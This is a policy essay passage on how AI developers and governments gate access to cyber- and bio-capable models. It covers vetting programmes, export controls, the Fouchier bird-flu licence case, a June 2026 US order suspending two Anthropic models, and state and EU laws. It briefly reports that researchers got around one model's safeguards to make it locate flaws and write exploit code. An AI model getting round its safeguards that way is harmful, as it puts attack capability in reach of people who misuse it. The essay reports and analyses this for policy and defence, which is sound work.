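An independent security researcher can get Defense Access with a paid account, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. This opens the programme to people who maintain open-source software in their spare time, who would be excluded if only organisations could apply. But an independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled. Access is even more restricted in biology, because OpenAI's trusted-access programme is for organisations and a scientist between jobs has no institution to apply through.

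Access also depends on location. Laboratories at US universities have their own route to GPT-Rosalind, whereas a university elsewhere needs a business or enterprise agreement with OpenAI. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Others had to wait while the company and the US government arranged wider access. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists and chemists would be limited to the weaker Opus models until the life-science programme opened. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

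OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme with a wider reach, which invites qualified applicants from any country to build defences against biological threats. An early member, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is developing software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons why the company might refuse an organisation: its legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. Under that version, the company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but an honest hospital could be refused because of its country's legal environment, which it cannot change.

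When AI companies decide who gets access to their models, they affect who can defend themselves against cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours those with contacts, and published criteria are fairer to everyone else. At the highest tier of access, though, the US government also takes part in the decision, as it did when it approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

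Screening will unavoidably exclude some honest people, because so few applicants intend harm. If 100,000 people apply and ten are malicious, a very good process might reject nine of the ten but also 5 per cent of the rest, or about 5,000 honest people. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever malicious applicants are rare. This makes appeals important. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and gives those who miss a higher tier any lower one they qualify for.

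Checking identity also reduces users' privacy. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic may store a scan of a person's ID, a photo or video, and facial measurements. A leak of those records could endanger a security researcher in a country that punishes such research.

But a developer that knows too little about its users can end up excluding all of them. On 12 June 2026 the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Techzine, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it could not keep serving only Americans. It paused both models for everyone, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the resulting frustration.

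### Less consistent testing of the less restricted versions

Evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard public release, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The paper found that trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users different versions of a model, had received "less consistent attention", although they can materially change a model's risk. The first of its five priorities is for developers to evaluate the biological risks of these programmes.

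Developers do test models with safeguards off. Anthropic, for example, ran its September biology evaluations on Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, and judged that the model was still below the next risk tier. Such tests measure what the model can do, but not how many unsuitable applicants get through vetting, how quickly the company would notice an approved scientist drifting towards dangerous work, or what a thief could do with an approved account before anyone closed it.

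Developers could test those things directly. They could pay people to apply under false pretences, as the MIT researchers did with DNA suppliers, and publish how many got in. They could also ask a few approved users to imitate an insider and measure how long it takes to detect them. DNA suppliers learned a good deal from one embarrassing test, and an AI developer would learn more if it ran its own before an outsider did. GovAI's recommendations would also give regulators standard reports on how well safeguards work, so they could compare companies' programmes.

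### Why vetting ends when the weights are public

All these programmes depend on the model staying on servers that the developer or its partners control. Even if a developer vetted everyone who first downloaded an open model, it could not vet the people who later got copies from them, as Meta learned with LLaMA.

The Select Agent Program controls pathogens fairly well even though they can multiply, much as model weights can be copied. But holding a stolen culture is illegal, while most people who have an open model's weights obtained them legally.

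Public weights can also weaken the checks on a hosted model. The leading open-weight models of autumn 2026 could already write working exploits for most of the flaws in Moonshot's test, and Anthropic requires Red Team Access for that work. A criminal or an honest researcher whom Anthropic turns away can download one of those models instead.

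## Legal reach: funding conditions, export controls and statutes

A company that denies an applicant access restricts only the use of its own model. A government can restrict everyone in its territory, but it needs a legal basis for doing so. In biology, the US government has mostly attached conditions to grants. Export law also applies to people who take no public money, but only when something crosses a border or passes to a foreigner. Several statutes now impose duties directly on AI developers, but most leave the decision to release a model with the company.

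### Conditions attached to grants

The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology works like a contract. The U.S. Government gave its agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write the policy into every life-science grant and contract. Recipients must accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decisions to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception. A researcher who lies about an experiment could therefore cost a university more than the grant was worth. An agency may also treat one employee's violation as the institution's, and the five-year exclusion from federal life-science money can apply to the whole institution.

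For a medical school that depends on NIH, losing federal funding is a more serious threat than most fines. But the policy requires less the further the work is from federal funding.

| Work | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| A federally funded project | No dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research; federal review of potential DGOF research |
| A privately funded project at an institution with federal life-science money | The institution must identify DGOF and potential DGOF research and report it each year. The policy only encourages it to stop DGOF research |
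| Any project at an institution without federal money | Nothing. The policy "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |
| Purely computational research | No prohibition, unless an entity of concern takes part |

A university could apparently use a foundation's money for an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund, provided that it reported the work every year, which few universities would want to do. A company with no federal grants would not have to report the work at all. It faces only a warning that neglecting oversight may count against it in future funding and contracting decisions. That warning might influence a vaccine maker that sells to the government, but probably not a start-up with private investors.

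### What this means for biological AI models

The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, so it covers a grant to train an AI model on viral genomes, but the exemption for computational work removes most of the consequences. Suppose a university uses NIH money to train a model that predicts which mutations help an influenza virus escape immunity, and publishes the weights. Escaping immunity is one of the policy's seven outcomes of concern, but the policy does not prevent the training or the release. The same team would need a review if it asked for money to build one of the predicted viruses. The policy does not apply at all if a stranger downloads the model and builds the virus in a private laboratory.

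There is a case for drawing the line there, because most designs fail when someone tries to make them, and a rule covering all computational biology would include an enormous amount of harmless work. The case gets weaker as models improve, because more of the difficulty then lies in the design.

The exemption may also be narrower than it looks, because it covers only "purely" computational research. The most informative training data come from laboratories that alter viruses and measure the effects, and those experiments fall under the policy if they are federally funded. The policy could therefore slow the production of new hazardous data, even though it does not cover models trained on data already published.

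The exception for entities of concern depends on who takes part and where. It denies federal money to a model of wheat genetics built with a laboratory in a country of concern, but does not exclude a model of viral escape built entirely in Texas. The Texan team can post the model's weights online, where the excluded laboratory can download them.

Some AI executives have asked for a law that would apply regardless of who funded the work. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 a group including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter urging lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Such a law would restrict what people could do with a design without regulating the models.

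### A licence to publish the bird flu paper

In early 2012 the Dutch government wanted some control over Ron Fouchier's paper on H5N1 bird flu, but it couldn't withdraw funding because NIH had paid for the work. Many officials would have liked to block publication outright, but no law allowed it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They could still use the European Union's 2009 export regulation.

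That regulation lists dangerous pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and also controls the "technology" for developing or producing them. Anyone who sends listed technology out of the EU, even by email, needs a licence. *Science* is an American journal, so the government treated the manuscript as an export. If Fouchier had published without a licence, he would have risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

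Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, writes that Fouchier applied for the licence under protest on 24 April 2012 and received it three days later, without conditions. The NSABB had already reversed its advice by then. Although the delay was short, Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to challenge the idea that a scientist needs a licence to publish.

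The regulation exempts information already in the public domain. It also exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to acquire knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier claimed both. He argued that his purpose was to understand the genetics of airborne spread. He also argued that virologists had known how to modify influenza viruses since 2000, and that the mutations he used had appeared in the pandemic viruses of the twentieth century.

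The foreign ministry answered that the project's overall aim might be fundamental but its individual experiments had practical objectives. It added that a known method can still produce a new result, and that two leading journals would hardly have accepted the bird flu papers if their results had not been new.

The district court in Haarlem sided with the government in September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court called making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal", as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, and said scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. It accepted that licensing could delay publication, but gave more weight to monitoring sensitive work.

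On this reading hardly any laboratory biology is basic, because nearly every experiment tries to make something happen. Fouchier had also weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier sometimes described the work as fundamental and at other times as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Any researcher in this position has the same difficulty, because the best argument for doing a risky experiment is its public-health benefit, which is also evidence that the experiment has a practical aim.

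The ruling also shared a common weakness of list-based rules, which is that they cover only what is listed. Fouchier was planning similar work on H7N9, a bird flu virus that had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43. He told CIDRAP News that he would need no licence for it because H7N9 was not on the EU's list.

### An appeal that settled nothing

In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 judgment without deciding whether it was right, which left open whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. Fouchier had already received his licence, so a ruling could not improve his position, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The Dutch government took the outcome as support for its approach, but *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) described a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis. To get an answer, a Dutch researcher would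 have to sue before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and hold back a finished paper for years.

Export law also fits publication badly, because a journal article has no named recipient. Charatsis points out that it is unclear whether the author or the editor is the exporter, and that a paper might need several licences if its reviewers live outside the EU. Publishing in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although the article would be available worldwide within minutes. Fouchier had already announced his main result at the Malta conference without a licence. European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone wrote about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens.

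Because public information is exempt, officials can act only before a paper is published; afterwards, anyone may send it anywhere. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, US rules contain a similar exception for software that is already widely disseminated. The published weights of a popular open model are therefore probably beyond export control, however capable the model is.

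### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. The department can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence, with immediate effect. Officials had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

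The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

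Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but outsiders gave it some support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The government has not published its own evidence.

On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed off even though it had more safeguards. This makes some sense because Fable was for the public, while Mythos went to a short list of known organisations.

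The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious flaws in its safeguards, and computing power for official tests. These commitments have no stated end date. Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

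### No review by other departments

An order that withdraws a product worldwide can get less scrutiny within the government than a sale to one foreign buyer. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications alongside the Commerce Department, but none of them had to approve the June letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

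Such letters exist so that a government that has found a real danger can act without waiting months. But the central question in this case, whether the Amazon method gave attackers anything new, was technical. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and that such assessments happen at CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, a few days of joint testing might have settled the question before anyone lost access.

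### Whether using a hosted model is an "export"

The department relied on two provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require licences where there is a risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises on export rules, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for concern about that risk. But it found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to cover all foreigners, including Canadians.

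Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set out three possibilities for what Anthropic would have been exporting: the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model.

A model's weights are the easiest thing to fit into export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But because a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, a rule about weights would mainly affect foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

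The answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer about a recipe would not qualify. The letter named the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that someone would need them to develop or use.

The letter restricted access itself, which contradicted the department's long-standing position. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau had advised that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power, although Congress does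 sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce a model, giving access to it comes close to giving it away. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With enough effort, someone can turn the version of a program that a computer runs back into readable source code, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The rules also do not treat the mere possibility of access to technology as a release of it. On the published arguments, the department's position looks weak.

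The controls ended before any court had to decide whether they were lawful. In *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that an American legal-technology firm with developers in Canada sued in late June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. A week later the department withdrew the requirement, which gave the government grounds to argue that nothing was left to decide. Fouchier's case ended similarly, with permission granted and the legal question open.

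The department could still give its power a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a temporary entry on its control list specifying the technical features that make a model subject to control. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered, and could challenge the published entry.

### GPT-5.6 and a request without an order

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and limited them to about 20 customers. The government had not sent OpenAI a letter, but the company said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials about the customers' participation. AsiaOne went further, reporting that the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from network defenders and others.

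Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed to Executive Order 14409, which rules out compulsory licensing. OpenAI released the models broadly the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

The official was right about the law, but a request is hard to refuse when it comes from someone who can restrict a company's models. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight. In July, when the House committee asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

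A request that a developer agrees to is also hard to challenge, because a rejected customer has no order to contest. The Dutch licence was a written decision that Fouchier's employer could take to court, and Legion LegalTech could sue over the letter to Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

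### What the statutes can stop

New York, California and Illinois have passed laws that apply to AI developers generally, whether or not they receive a grant or export anything. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Main duties | Can officials stop a release? |
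|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models. For the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights | Not by withholding approval, since none is needed. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
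| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to the other two states, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

The EU's power to demand a withdrawal is the strongest in the table. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power suits hosted models, which developers can switch off in Europe. If a model is open-weight, the developer can take down the download page, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

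The state laws affect releases indirectly. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer promises in its framework to put certain safeguards in place before a release, that promise becomes enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. The strictest duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest single penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

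In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general sue.

Anthropic, the company that suffered most from the June order, still wants the federal government to have the power to block unsafe releases. In its statement of 12 June, it supported doing this through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This position partly serves Anthropic's own interests, since a large company can bear the cost of such a process more easily than a small competitor. A statute would still fix some of the faults of the June episode, because it could specify what evidence officials need, who has to agree and how quickly a company can appeal. Officials can issue an "is informed" letter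 without settling any of this beforehand.

### Models from other countries

Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce the disputed demonstration that worried the government included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The June letter did not affect Kimi K2.7, so Americans could still use it during the almost three weeks when they could not use Fable 5.

None of the American measures would have closed that gap. Moonshot does not depend on US research grants. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they would not cover a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China. The state laws' revenue thresholds would exempt many foreign developers, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there. The EU's law applies to any general-purpose model offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based, but the Commission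 would also struggle to collect fines and would face the same problem with copies.

The United States has a tool aimed at imports, Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which lets the Commerce Department restrict transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. In principle, the department could use it to forbid American companies from building products on a Chinese model. Large companies would probably obey, but a criminal who had already downloaded the weights would not, and honest users who gave up the model would have fewer tools for defence.

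Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser of Four Corners Analysis conclude from the June episode that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They would prefer the United States to regulate AI at home, as China and European states do. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show much about market share, but the damage to trust is easier to believe. A European hospital that lost its security tool on a Friday evening has good reason to want one that the US government cannot switch off, such as an open-weight model.

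A national restriction can still be useful. A US restriction on a leading hosted model can delay the wider spread of its hacking abilities by the few months that open models lag behind closed ones, which is enough time to fix a good deal of software. The delay will be shorter if open models narrow that gap, and Moonshot has since published the weights of the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Biosecurity oversight had met the same limit with the privately funded horsepox synthesis, which only Canadian regulators could have stopped. The 2026 policy applies American standards abroad only to research funded by American grants, and otherwise "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research. China's government is best placed to prevent the publication of a Chinese open-weight model, but it would have to agree that the model was dangerous before anyone uploaded the weights.
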